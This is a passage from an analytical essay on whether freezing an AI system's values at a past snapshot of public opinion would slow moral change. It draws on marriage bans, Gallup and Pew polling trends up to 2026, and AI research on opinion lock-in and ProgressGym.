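An AI system held to old values could slow both kinds of change. It could discourage adults from changing their minds. Younger generations would still replace older ones, but the system could influence the views that young people bring into adulthood. If Kiley and Vaisey are right that most dispositions form early, a chatbot's influence on teenagers matters more than its influence on adults. The effect would then take decades to show in national polls, because each year's new adults are a small part of the population.

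Same-sex marriage gives a sense of the largest possible effect on adults. Support was 11% in 1988 and had risen by about 60 points by 2022. Suppose that an adviser had somehow stopped every adult from changing their mind, and that cohort replacement had still produced a third of the rise:

11 + 60 / 3 = 31%

Opponents would still have been in the majority in 2022. This extends Baunach's estimate beyond the period she studied, and no adviser could stop everyone from changing their mind. But a frozen standard could block far more change when opinion shifts mainly because people change their minds than when it shifts mainly through new generations.

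Much of what changes people's minds happens away from any adviser. When Pew asked people in 2013 why they had come to support same-sex marriage, about a third said they knew someone who was gay. A quarter mentioned getting older, becoming more open or thinking about the issue more. A chatbot can influence how someone thinks about an issue, but it can't prevent a relative from coming out. However, people may not know why they changed their minds. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) notes that researchers know a great deal about who supports same-sex marriage but have little evidence about what causes attitudes to change.

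A chatbot would have more influence over how people frame a question. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite experiments in which people became more accepting of marriage rights after reading appeals that challenged the idea that gay rights are inherently a religious issue. In the 2000s, campaigners and the media increasingly described same-sex marriage as a matter of civil rights. A chatbot frozen in 1990 might have kept describing it as a matter of religious morality, and its users would have seen the civil rights argument less often.

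### Marriage bans in state constitutions

Between 2004 and 2006, voters in 23 American states added bans on same-sex marriage to their state constitutions, 13 in 2004, two in 2005 and eight in 2006. Support ranged from about 52% in South Dakota to 86% in Mississippi. Arizona's voters rejected a ban in 2006 but passed a narrower one two years later. These amendments are perhaps the closest thing to a real values freeze in recent American history, because they protected the majority's view from later legislators and state judges.

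The 23 bans on same-sex marriage did not stop national opinion from changing. Support for same-sex marriage first passed 50% in 2011, when all the bans were still in force, and kept rising for another decade.

Virginia's constitutional ban on same-sex marriage shows how such a freeze works. Voters approved it in November 2006 with 57% of the vote, according to WSLS's *Virginia voters to decide fate of same-sex marriage ban in state constitution* (2026). The amendment also barred the state from recognising any relationship meant to "approximate the design, qualities, significance, or effects of marriage", which ruled out civil unions. National polls at the time found the public far more divided on civil unions than on marriage. Voters had to accept or reject the whole text, so the amendment may have locked in more than most people wanted.

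Removing the ban required both chambers of Virginia's legislature to approve identical wording twice, with an election to the lower chamber in between, and then required voters to agree. Metro Weekly's *Virginia Voters Repeal Ban on Same-Sex Marriage* (2026) recounts that Republican legislators kept repeal proposals from leaving committee for years. Meanwhile, federal courts made the ban unenforceable in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015.

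On 3 November 2026, Virginians voted on whether to remove the ban on same-sex marriage, affirm that two adults may marry "regardless of sex, gender, or race", and require equal treatment of all valid marriages, according to WTVR's *Virginia same-sex marriage constitutional amendment passes, AP projects*. In *Virginia's three amendments drew mixed results in 21 cities, counties*, Guerra reported unofficial returns of 57.9% in favour. The state was due to certify the result on 7 December, according to Woods in *Judge to decide Dec. 4*, and a pastor had asked a court to invalidate it on procedural grounds. If the result stands, the new text takes effect on 1 January 2027, exactly twenty years after the ban did.

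The share of voters on the side of same-sex couples rose from 43% in 2006 to about 58% in 2026. Support for same-sex marriage itself probably rose more, because some of the 43% may have opposed it but thought the ban went too far. Opinion still varied widely across the state. In Charlottesville, a university city, 87% voted for repeal, while 85% in rural Buchanan County voted against it. WVTF reported in *Most Black Virginians said yes to abortion, fewer to same-sex marriage* (2026) that early analysis suggested support was as low as 30% in some Black communities.

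Older bans have stayed in the text even longer. Alabama's 1901 constitution forbade the legislature to legalise marriage between Black and white people. The Supreme Court made that clause unenforceable in 1967, but voters did not remove it until November 2000, when about 41% voted to keep it. Kiley and Vaisey note that just over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, so Alabama's voters in 2000 were about as divided as the country had been almost thirty years earlier. In 2006, Alabama adopted its ban on same-sex marriage.

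| Ban | Adopted | Courts ended its force | Voters removed it | Share for removal | Years without force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, interracial marriage | 1901 | 1967 | 2000 | 59% | 33 |
| Colorado, same-sex marriage | 2006 | 2014 | 2024 | 64% | 10 |
| Virginia, same-sex marriage | 2006 | 2014 | 2026 | 58% | 12 |

Most of the other 21 bans from 2004 to 2006, including those in Texas and Georgia, still seem to be in their state constitutions. They have no force now, but they could come back into force without a new vote, even if most people have abandoned the standard they set. Supporters of repeal in Virginia argued that the old ban there would return immediately if the Supreme Court reversed *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Similar fears grew after the court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision on abortion, according to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026).

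The amendments clearly entrenched the law. Without the federal courts, same-sex couples might have had to wait until 2027 to marry in Virginia, about fifteen years after most Americans came to support same-sex marriage, though campaigners might have forced a vote sooner. The courts could end Virginia's ban because a higher law overrode the state constitution. A values freeze would have no such higher law unless someone designed one.

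It is harder to tell whether the bans also slowed changes in opinion. Laws can influence attitudes. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite a study by Flores and Barclay, which found that after a state legalised same-sex unions or marriage, its residents were much more likely to become more accepting than less. A state that kept its ban would have missed this effect. They also cite research that found anti-gay sentiment increased after federal legalisation in some states that had not legalised same-sex unions or marriage themselves. States that passed bans already differed from the others in religion and politics, so simply comparing their later opinion would not isolate the effect of the bans.

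### Machines as moral advisers

People can see a marriage ban and argue against it, but an AI system's influence on its users may be harder to notice. *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (Kenward and Sinclair, 2021) argues that this influence could slow moral progress even if the system works exactly as its designers intended.

They argue that commercial pressure leads companies to build machines that reflect prevailing views, because people tend to trust a machine whose moral judgments match their own. People then come to rely on these machines too heavily, as pilots do on an autopilot, and lose some of their ability and motivation to question them. Moral progress has usually depended on a minority persuading the majority, through arguments, personal example or sacrifice. If people hand moral decisions to a machine, the minority has fewer chances to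 persuade them.

Kenward and Sinclair compare a frozen standard with what legal scholars call "frozen accidents". English employment law still contains rules designed for master and servant. Later laws built on those rules, which made them difficult to remove, and people found reasons to defend them. A public-values benchmark could become entrenched in the same way if developers used it to train systems, regulators wrote it into their tests and companies designed products to pass those tests. Changing one entry could then require changes to the systems, the tests and the products.

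Kenward and Sinclair doubt that giving machines more progressive values would solve the problem. An engineer who chose such values would lack the democratic legitimacy of one who followed public opinion. Users might also resent moral advice from a machine that seemed self-righteous. Psychologists have found this resentment toward people who set a moral example, but Kenward and Sinclair knew of no research on whether machines provoke it.

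They also expected machines to be poor at moral persuasion, because a machine can give reasons but cannot set an example that people identify with. Later experiments have shown that talking with a chatbot can change people's opinions. This weakens that part of the argument, but it makes the original worry more serious, because a frozen chatbot may also be able to persuade people to keep the opinions they already have.

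The argument considers only cases where a machine replaces a more progressive voice, but a machine could also replace a less progressive one. A chatbot that reproduced the national answers of 1991 on interracial marriage, for example, would have expressed approval more often than a typical Southern neighbour. For users with such neighbours, a frozen benchmark could speed up change at first and hold it back only after local opinion had passed the 1991 national level. Kenward and Sinclair offer no new data, so the size of either effect is unknown.

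### ProgressGym's three tasks

ProgressGym, by Qiu and colleagues, is an attempt to study such questions using historical language models as stand-ins for people of the past. Its 38 gigabytes of text run from 1221 to 2022 and include books, newspapers and legal documents. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3, an openly available language model, for each of nine centuries, making 18 models in all. The smaller version has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and the larger has 70 billion. They then used about 5,100 questions to summarise each model's values as 19 scores, including how far its answers favour lying or causing harm.

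ProgressGym sets three tasks for a method of aligning AI with human values:

- In PG-Follow, the method sees each century's preferences in turn and has to keep the AI system's values close to them.
- In PG-Predict, it has to bring the system's values close to those of later centuries as well.
- In PG-Coevolve, the AI system also influences the simulated people, because the researchers train the historical model on the system's answers. They then compare the resulting path of values with the one in the historical texts.

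PG-Follow tests for lag. Its score adds up, over the centuries, the similarity between the system's 19 value scores and those of the people it serves:

score = Σ similarity(AI values in century n, human values in century n)

A system frozen in the thirteenth century would presumably lose points as human values moved away from its own. PG-Coevolve comes closer to testing for entrenchment, because the simulated people's values might change less when the system keeps repeating older values to them.

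The published results, however, do not compare a frozen system with an updated one. Some of the methods realign the system to each new century, while others project past changes forward and align it to the projection. Scores on PG-Coevolve ranged only from about 36.5 to 39. The simplest projection did worse than both following current values and a more complex projection, which suggests that designers should be careful about extending a trend in opinion. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

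The simulated people are also a weak substitute for real ones. Qiu and colleagues found that their models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and nearly all the texts are in English. Each step covers a century, so everything between 1960 and 2000 falls within one step. A designer could not use ProgressGym to find out whether a freeze in 1990 would have slowed acceptance of same-sex marriage by five years.

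### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop between chatbots and their users. A chatbot learns what people believe and repeats it to them. They become more confident, and the chatbot learns from them again. Each side treats the other as an independent source, so both count the same evidence repeatedly.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people trying to estimate some quantity. Each person gathers their own noisy evidence and also listens to the system, which learns from everyone. Let λ₁ be how much the system trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the system, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

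(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, this happens if both levels of trust are above 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the product is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. Qiu, He and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so even a group of millions of users may not meet the condition.

They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each held an opinion on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the model whose only information was the group's beliefs. On all four topics, the group's opinions lost most of their diversity and moved towards one end of the range. In the run on the legacy of the judge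 Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two clusters and after 200 rounds were tightly packed near one extreme.

The simulated people never met a friend with a different experience or saw new evidence, either of which might have kept their opinions from converging. Language models may also agree with an authority more readily than people do. The simulation shows that the loop can produce lock-in, but not how often it does among real users.

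Qiu, He and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, and checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new version of the model replaced an old one. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend at that date suggests that the new version had some effect.

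On their main measure of diversity, which covers ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend turned downwards at all three model replacements they could test. Over the whole year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and are not certain what caused the drops.

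The measure also captures the variety of ideas people raise, which can fall without any change in their opinions. If half the users argue for abortion rights and half against, they hold opposite views but use many of the same ideas. Qiu, He and colleagues cite other laboratory studies that did find less diverse opinions after people used language models. They regard recommender systems as the closest comparison, and research on whether those systems trap people in echo chambers has produced conflicting results.

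### A frozen adviser in the same model

None of this tests a values freeze, because the chatbots in the model, the simulation and WildChat all changed in response to people or could have done so. A system that learned nothing from its users would have λ₁ = 0. The left side of the condition above would then be zero for any number of users, so the feedback loop could not cause lock-in. This part of the research supports a freeze, but only if the developer also keeps user data out of the other parts of training.

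A frozen adviser could still slow change in another way. Suppose that a user forms a view from personal experience and from the adviser's fixed opinion, and gives that opinion the weight of k experiences. After t experiences of their own,

user's view = (t × average experience + k × frozen advice) / (t + k)

If k is 10, the advice makes up half of the user's view after 10 experiences and a tenth after 90. The frozen adviser slows change, but its influence shrinks as the user gains experience.

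The result is different if the user treats every repetition of the advice as new evidence. Suppose that the user hears the advice once for every experience and gives it a weight of w each time. Then t cancels out:

user's view = (average experience + w × frozen advice) / (1 + w)

With w at 0.25, the frozen advice makes up a fifth of the user's view however long they live. If a user's own experience pointed to 100 on a scale of support and the adviser stayed at 0, the user would remain at 80. That is enough to change a national percentage, but it doesn't stop opinion from moving. Real users could also ignore an adviser that seemed old-fashioned, which would reduce w over time, though a chatbot that sounded current while relying on old values would be harder to discount.

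### Entrenchment or lag

Of these cases, only the marriage bans show entrenchment under a real freeze, and they entrenched law. Virginia's legislators could use the amendment to block repeal even after most Americans had come to support same-sex marriage. National opinion kept changing, so for public values the amendments are evidence of lag rather than entrenchment. The studies of legalisation suggest that the bans may also have slowed opinion change in some states, but they do not show by how much.

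The AI research shows how opinion could become entrenched, but not yet that a frozen benchmark causes this. In the research that Weidinger and colleagues cite, models did worse on newer text. That is evidence only of lag, as would be any finding that a model repeats outdated opinions, because entrenchment requires a change in what users themselves think.

An experiment could test this. Qiu, He and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, so that researchers could assign people to different versions at random. One group could receive answers based on an old snapshot, and the other answers based on current polls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference on a question that divides people evenly, each group would need about

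2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800 people

Interviewing the same people before and after would reduce that number. But a recent snapshot would differ little from current polls on most questions, so the two groups would hear nearly the same advice. A snapshot from 1990 would give a stronger test, but a chatbot using it would tell some gay participants that their relationships were wrong.

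## 2022: what the snapshot holds and what has moved since

A developer who wanted the public's values from just before ChatGPT's release could not get them from a single source. The best-known datasets for comparing language models with public opinion came out in 2023, but many of their answers were collected before 2022. Gallup did ask its list of moral questions in May 2022, six months before the release, when many attitudes were at their most permissive.

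### The datasets and their dates

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 surveys that Pew ran between April 2017 and July 2021. Thirteen of the surveys took place before 2020, and they supply nearly nine in ten of the questions. Using OpinionQA as the 2022 snapshot would therefore mostly freeze opinions from the late 2010s. Opinions can shift within a few years. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 64% in May 2017 to 71% in May 2022.

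*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* presents the dataset as a probe rather than a target. Developers can use it to see where a model's answers differ from those of particular groups, but the paper warns against optimising for it indiscriminately, because an exact match with American opinion may not be desirable.

The main dataset on opinion in other countries is GlobalOpinionQA, from *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. Those surveys began in 2002, so a developer would have to check the year of each answer before calling it 2022 opinion. The dataset stores an average for each country, and countries can differ widely. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83%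 of Russians chose the economy. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that opinions keep changing and that it is unclear what to do when people within a country disagree.

The other 353 questions come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, whose fieldwork took about five years and ended in 2022. Interviewers questioned Americans in 2017 and Britons in 2022, so a "world of 2022" built from this wave would mix answers from before and after the pandemic. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and questionnaires in over 50 languages. When the survey repeats a question from an earlier wave, it reuses the earlier translation, which makes answers easier to compare over time.

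### Gallup's list in 2022 and 2026

Gallup's May surveys are a better guide to what has changed since 2022 because they repeat the same questions each year. The first row of the table comes from a separate question about the law, and the other rows give the share of respondents who call each behaviour morally acceptable.

| View | May 2022 | May 2025 | May 2026 | Lock-in gap, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
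| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 71% | 68% | 65% | −6 points |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 71% | 64% | 62% | −9 points |
| Birth control | 92% | 90% | 83% | −9 points |
| Gambling | 71% | 63% | 57% | −14 points |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 70% | 67% | 58% | −12 points |
| Sex between unmarried people | 76% | 68% | 65% | −11 points |
| Sex between teenagers | 46% | 41% | 35% | −11 points |
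| Divorce | 81% | 75% | 74% | −7 points |
| Stem-cell research | 63% | 63% | 59% | −4 points |

Acceptance also fell by 11 points for cloning animals, by seven for medical testing on animals, and by three each for abortion, the death penalty and wearing fur. The average fall across these 13 behaviours was eight points in four years. The comparison leaves out several behaviours that few people accepted in 2022, such as extramarital affairs and polygamy, where acceptance had less room to fall.

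Most majority views from 2022 are still held by a majority. Abortion and animal testing were each acceptable to 52% in 2022, and neither is now acceptable to a majority. The change on abortion is well within sampling error. Opinion on sex between teenagers was almost evenly divided in 2022, and a majority now calls it wrong. A chatbot that stored only the majority's answer in 2022 would still agree with the public on the other behaviours in the table.

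Some of the movement since 2022 is recent. Acceptance of births outside marriage rose from 45% when Gallup first asked in 2002 to 70% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 58% in 2026, the same as in 2014. Nine points of that 12-point drop came between May 2025 and May 2026, so a tester who made the comparison a year earlier would have found a gap of only −3 points. Acceptance of birth control fell nine points, seven of them in the last year. Most of the decline in acceptance of gay relations came earlier, between 2022 and 2023.

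These figures are all American. Australian support for costly climate action fell over the same years, but that is a different subject, so it cannot confirm the trend on sex and marriage.

### Which changes exceed sampling error?

In 2026, Gallup gave a margin of four points for the whole sample, which answered the question about same-sex marriage, and five points for each moral behaviour, which about 750 people judged. If the 2022 margins were the same, the margins on the two kinds of comparison are

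same-sex marriage: √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

moral behaviours: √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

The six-point fall in support for same-sex marriage barely exceeds its margin of error. Because Gallup rounds its percentages, the actual difference between the two samples could be anywhere from five to seven points. The nine-point fall in acceptance of gay relations exceeds its margin of 7.1 points. The falls for gambling and births outside marriage are well beyond that margin, but the seven-point fall for divorce is within it.

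Averaging several years gives a stricter test because it relies less on any one survey. Pooling three surveys on each side divides the margin of error by √3.

| View | Average, 2020–2022 | Average, 2024–2026 | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations are acceptable | 68.7% | 63.3% | −5.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Same-sex marriages should be valid | 69.3% | 67.3% | −2.0 points | 3.3 points |

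On this test, the fall in acceptance of gay relations is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in support for same-sex marriage could be. Support for same-sex marriage has slipped a little every year since 2023, so the averages may understate a decline that is still under way. Still, citing only the 71% and the 65% would make the change look more certain than it is.

The measured change also depends on the starting date. In May 2022, acceptance of ten of the 19 behaviours then on Gallup's list was at or tied with a record high, according to *Americans Say Birth Control, Divorce Most 'Morally Acceptable'*. Acceptance of abortion passed 50% for the first time that month, after the press published a leaked draft of the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. A record high is more likely than an ordinary reading to contain some upward sampling error, so a modest fall afterwards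 is unsurprising. Freezing Gallup's figures from May 2019 instead would have stored 63% for both gay relations and same-sex marriage, with gaps to 2026 of −1 and +2 points respectively.

Changes of this size would look small in the scores researchers give to language models. OpinionQA measures how far the answers in one distribution would have to move along the list of options to match another, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. With two options, this reduces to

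score = 1 − difference between the two shares

Excluding people with no opinion, support for same-sex marriage was 71.7% in 2022 and 67.0% in 2026. A model that reproduced the 2022 answers exactly would score about 0.95 against the public of 2026 on this question. The nine models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* scored between 0.66 and 0.82 against Americans of different political ideologies, averaged over many questions. For those early models, failing to match public opinion in the first place was a larger problem than four years of change in opinion would have been.

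### Republicans and everyone else

National support for same-sex marriage fell mainly because Republicans' support did. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 55% of Republicans favoured it in 2022 and 37% do now. Independents' support fell by six points to 67%, and Democrats' stayed at 87%. To see roughly how much each group contributed, suppose that 30% of adults are Republicans and 40% are independents:

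Republicans: 0.30 × 18 ≈ 5.4 points

independents: 0.40 × 6 ≈ 2.4 points

Republicans would then account for about two-thirds of the decline. (The two figures add up to more than the national fall of six points, which can happen because the estimates for each party are imprecise and people change parties.)

The seven-point drop in acceptance of gay relations between 2022 and 2023 was even more one-sided. Gallup's *Fewer in U.S. Say Same-Sex Relations Morally Acceptable* found that Republican acceptance fell from 56% to 41% in that year. It has since fallen to 35%, about where it stood between 2005 and 2014. A benchmark that stored Republicans' answers separately in 2022 would have recorded majority acceptance, which lasted only from 2020 to 2022.

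Party explains less of the change on other subjects. Republican acceptance of births outside marriage fell from 61% in 2020 to 44% in 2026. But between 2025 and 2026 the broadest declines were among independents, whose acceptance fell by 14 points for divorce, 13 each for gambling and births outside marriage, and 11 for birth control, according to Gallup. Republicans became 12 points more accepting of divorce over the same year. These figures are noisy, since the margin of error on a change within a group of 250 people is more than eight points, and there is no obvious reason why Republicans alone would have become more accepting of divorce so quickly.

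### Why acceptance may have fallen

Gallup changed its method during this period. Its description of the 2026 survey lists party identification among the characteristics it weights respondents to match, and the description of Gallup's 2023 survey does not. If earlier samples contained too many Democrats, the new weighting would lower acceptance even if nobody had changed their mind. The possible effect is small, however. Moving three percentage points of the sample from Democrats to Republicans would change support for same-sex marriage by

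0.03 × (87 − 37) = 1.5 points

The effect on gambling would probably be even smaller, because majorities in both parties accept it. Weighting by party also cannot explain the fall among Republicans.

Question order is another possible cause of the drop to 64% in 2023, but it probably explains very little of it. Gallup asked about changing one's gender in 2021 and 2023 but not in 2022. It reads the list in random order, so in years with that item, about half of the respondents who heard both questions would have heard it before the one on gay relations. If hearing it first made them less accepting, the 2022 figure would be too high by comparison. But 69% accepted gay relations in 2021, even with the item on the list.

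The 2026 sample may have been unusual, as has happened before in Gallup's series. In May 2009, acceptance of divorce fell from 70% to 62%, gambling from 63% to 58%, and births outside marriage from 55% to 51%. A year later, all three had recovered most of the loss. Acceptance of birth control and of births outside marriage fell mostly in the last year, so both could recover in 2027. Acceptance of gay relations has been at 64% or below in four surveys in a row, so an unusual sample is a poor explanation for that decline.

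A real fall can also be temporary. Acceptance of gay relations fell from 67% in 2018 to 63% in 2019, then rose to its peak in 2022. Gallup's analyst, reviewing the figures up to 2025, thought it was too early to tell whether the later decline was temporary or lasting. Further declines in 2026 make a lasting one somewhat more likely.

Age differences give mixed evidence about what will last. In 2026, 81% of adults under 35 accepted gay relations, compared with 48% of those aged 55 or over. If people keep their present views, acceptance will rise again as younger generations replace older ones. But the 2025 review found that young adults had recently become much less accepting of pornography and of sex between teenagers, so generational replacement would not necessarily return acceptance of either to its 2022 level.

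The Republican figures are consistent with a partisan reaction. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes meant to promote acceptance of LGBTQ+ people and other groups. Axios' *Americans' morals hit a puritanical streak* (2026) connects the wider decline with a Republican resurgence, a revival of religion among young men and a backlash against LGBTQ+ advances. The timing is weak evidence that any of these caused the change.

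Republican acceptance of gay relations fell under President Biden and did not recover under President Trump. By May 2026 it was lower than in 2023, so the fall does not seem to have been simply a protest against a Democratic president. Some Republican answers do depend on who is in office. In Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low*, the share of Republicans who said the nation's moral values were getting worse was 97% in 2023, under Biden, and 39% in 2025, after Trump returned. It rose to 67% in 2026. If the fall in acceptance is a partisan reaction, it is more likely a reaction to party leaders and media than to the president's party.

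ChatGPT, which appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, is a poor explanation for the drop in acceptance of gay relations between them. Pew Research Center found in March 2023 that only 14% of American adults had tried it. For those users alone to produce a seven-point national fall, half of them would have had to switch from accepting gay relations to not accepting them. The fall was also concentrated among Republicans. Models of that period trained on human feedback tended to give answers closer to those of liberals, so a chatbot that persuaded people of its answers would probably have raised acceptance.

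Chatbots could have contributed more to the declines of 2025 and 2026, when far more people used them. Gallup's tables for that survey break answers down by sex, race, age, education, party and income, but not by use of chatbots or social media. A pollster testing this explanation would need to follow the same people over several years and compare those who began using a chatbot with similar people who did not. Even then, people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their views.

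Acceptance of gay relations therefore probably did fall, mostly among Republicans. The 2027 survey will be a better test of the changes on births outside marriage and birth control than any theory about the 2026 results.

### What the 2022 record leaves out

Gallup has no 2022 figure for the share of Americans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable. The share was 46% in 2021, 43% in 2023, 44% in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. For 2022, a developer could use the 2021 figure, which gives a lock-in gap of −8 points, or the midpoint of the 2021 and 2023 figures, which gives about −6.5. With a margin of 7.1 points, only the −8 gap would count as a change beyond sampling error. A majority called changing one's gender morally wrong in every survey, so the choice affects only a benchmark that stores percentages rather than the majority view.

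The difference between the parties has widened, which the national figure again does not show. Acceptance among Republicans fell from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026. Among Democrats it was 67% in 2021 and 70% in 2023, then fell 11 points in the last year to 60%. A developer who filled the gap in 2022 by assuming that Democrats' views would not change would have seemed right until this year.

A developer could use Gallup's 2021 figures on interracial marriage and the legality of gay relations with little harm. Doing the same is riskier for a subject that people have only just begun to think about, as was the case with artificial intelligence in 2022.

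OpinionQA includes 43 questions on robots, 17 on driverless vehicles and seven on voice assistants. One asks how often digital assistants respond accurately to commands. Another asks whether people would feel better or worse about computer programs making hiring decisions if the programs used applicants' social media posts. These were sensible questions in 2017 and 2018, but they provide little evidence of whether people think a chatbot should give moral advice or that AI could cause a catastrophe.

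Public concern about AI rose sharply soon after the proposed freeze date. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 10% |
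| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Pew surveys thousands of people each time, so the 14-point rise between 2022 and 2023 is far larger than sampling error. A benchmark frozen in 2022 would have recorded that most Americans were not mainly concerned about AI, which was out of date within a year. The December 2022 survey took place a couple of weeks after ChatGPT's release, when few people had tried it. The figure has hardly moved since 2023, which suggests that many people formed a view quickly and kept it. The question is too broad to show what people fear, since people worried about losing a job and people worried about human extinction would give the same answer.

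The moral status of AI, meaning whether and how much an AI system's own interests matter, is less settled still. The Sentience Institute ran its survey on AI, morality and sentience in 2021 and 2023, so there is no 2022 data on this subject either. In 2023, about one in five American adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to feel, for example, pleasure and pain. If sentient AI existed, 38% would have supported legal rights for it. But 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans. Moral concern for such systems and opposition to building them had both grown since 2021.

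The two bans may have less support than those figures suggest. The institute asks people whether they agree with a statement, and that format made a ban on slaughterhouses look far more popular than it proved to be when people voted on one. Respondents also had to imagine systems that most experts did not think existed. But many respondents believed both that sentient machines would deserve protection and that nobody should build them. A developer who stored the answer to only one of those questions would not record that people held both views.

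Users ask chatbots whether chatbots are conscious and how much people should fear AI. To give answers that reflect the public's considered views, a developer would need surveys taken after people had used these systems, but by then the systems might already have influenced those views. The public in 2022 was free of that influence mainly because it had so little experience with them.

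## What the earlier dates imply for a freeze at 2022

All three earlier snapshots held majority views that most Americans later gave up. In 1958, 94% disapproved of marriage between Black and white people. In 1988, 68% opposed a right to marry for same-sex couples, and in August 2005, 59% still said that such marriages should not be valid. The argument from this record against a freeze at 2022 runs as follows:

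1. The snapshots of 1960, 1990 and 2005 each held majority views that the public later rejected.
2. People at the time could not reliably tell which views those would be.
3. Nothing shows that 2022 differs in either respect.
4. So a 2022 snapshot probably holds majority views that the public will later reject, and nobody can reliably say which.

These steps predict what people will think, which is not the same as what is right. To conclude that a freeze would be a mistake, one more premise is needed:

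5. Many of those later views will be better than the ones they replace, and shutting them out would do more harm than shutting out the worse ones would do good.

The first premise is secure, although the famous cases make it look stronger than it is. A rough count of Gallup's moral questions suggested that between a tenth and a fifth of majority verdicts reverse within 20 to 30 years. Even the lower figure is enough for step 4. Gallup's list had 19 behaviours in 2022, and if each verdict has a 10% chance of reversing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

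1 − 0.9^19 ≈ 86%

Attitudes to sex and family tend to move together, so the true figure is lower. But one reversal in 19 is a modest prediction.

### Williams on unknown wrongdoing

The argument can also be made philosophically, without polls. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably guilty of some grave wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to inconvenience), large in scale, and partly the responsibility of many members of society.

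Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every past society oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, exploited foreigners or tortured prisoners, and he suspects that many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation with no such blind spots. Williams adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. This supports premise 3 by putting the burden of proof on anyone who thinks 2022 was special.

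His second argument counts the ways to be wrong. Suppose that we are 95% confident in each of 15 independent judgments, for example that legal abortion is not a catastrophe and that the high rate of imprisonment is not one either. The chance that all 15 are right is

0.95^15 ≈ 46%

so it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong. The result depends heavily on independence. If the judgments stood or fell together, the chance of any error would be only 5%. If the errors excluded one another, it would be 15 × 5 = 75%. Williams thinks that many do exclude one another, since a society can punish criminals too harshly or too leniently but not both. The 5% is only an illustration, though he considers it conservative.

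His candidates show how hard it would be to play safe. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrong of killing grows with consciousness, then slaughtering a hundred million of them a year in the United States may be a catastrophe. If human fetuses have a full right to life, abortion is a catastrophe. If fetuses don't matter morally, society has pressed many women into accepting life-changing burdens for no good reason. He also lists neglect of the world's poor and of future generations, and the roughly 800,000 American couples who break a solemn promise each year by divorcing. Storing the majority's answers to these questions in a benchmark would mean taking a side on each of them.

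Williams concludes that a society should invest in moral and scientific inquiry and stay flexible enough to act on what it learns. He gives two American examples of inflexibility. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and prevented later amendments on the subject, but the states did not ratify it. The Prohibition amendment banned alcohol outright instead of giving Congress the power to regulate it, so people who had seen the ban's effects needed a supermajority to end it.

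The philosopher John Danaher accepts much of Williams's argument but doubts his proposal to make society easier to change. In *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), he points out that if moral uncertainty is as deep as Williams thinks, making society easier to change is also dangerous. Revolutionaries have seized power in the name of new moral ideas and brought ruin, and constitutions fix some values partly to guard against this. If some moral knowledge is secure, people will use it to restrain reform, and the result will be more conservative than Williams expects. Forethought also accepts that humane values and liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive.

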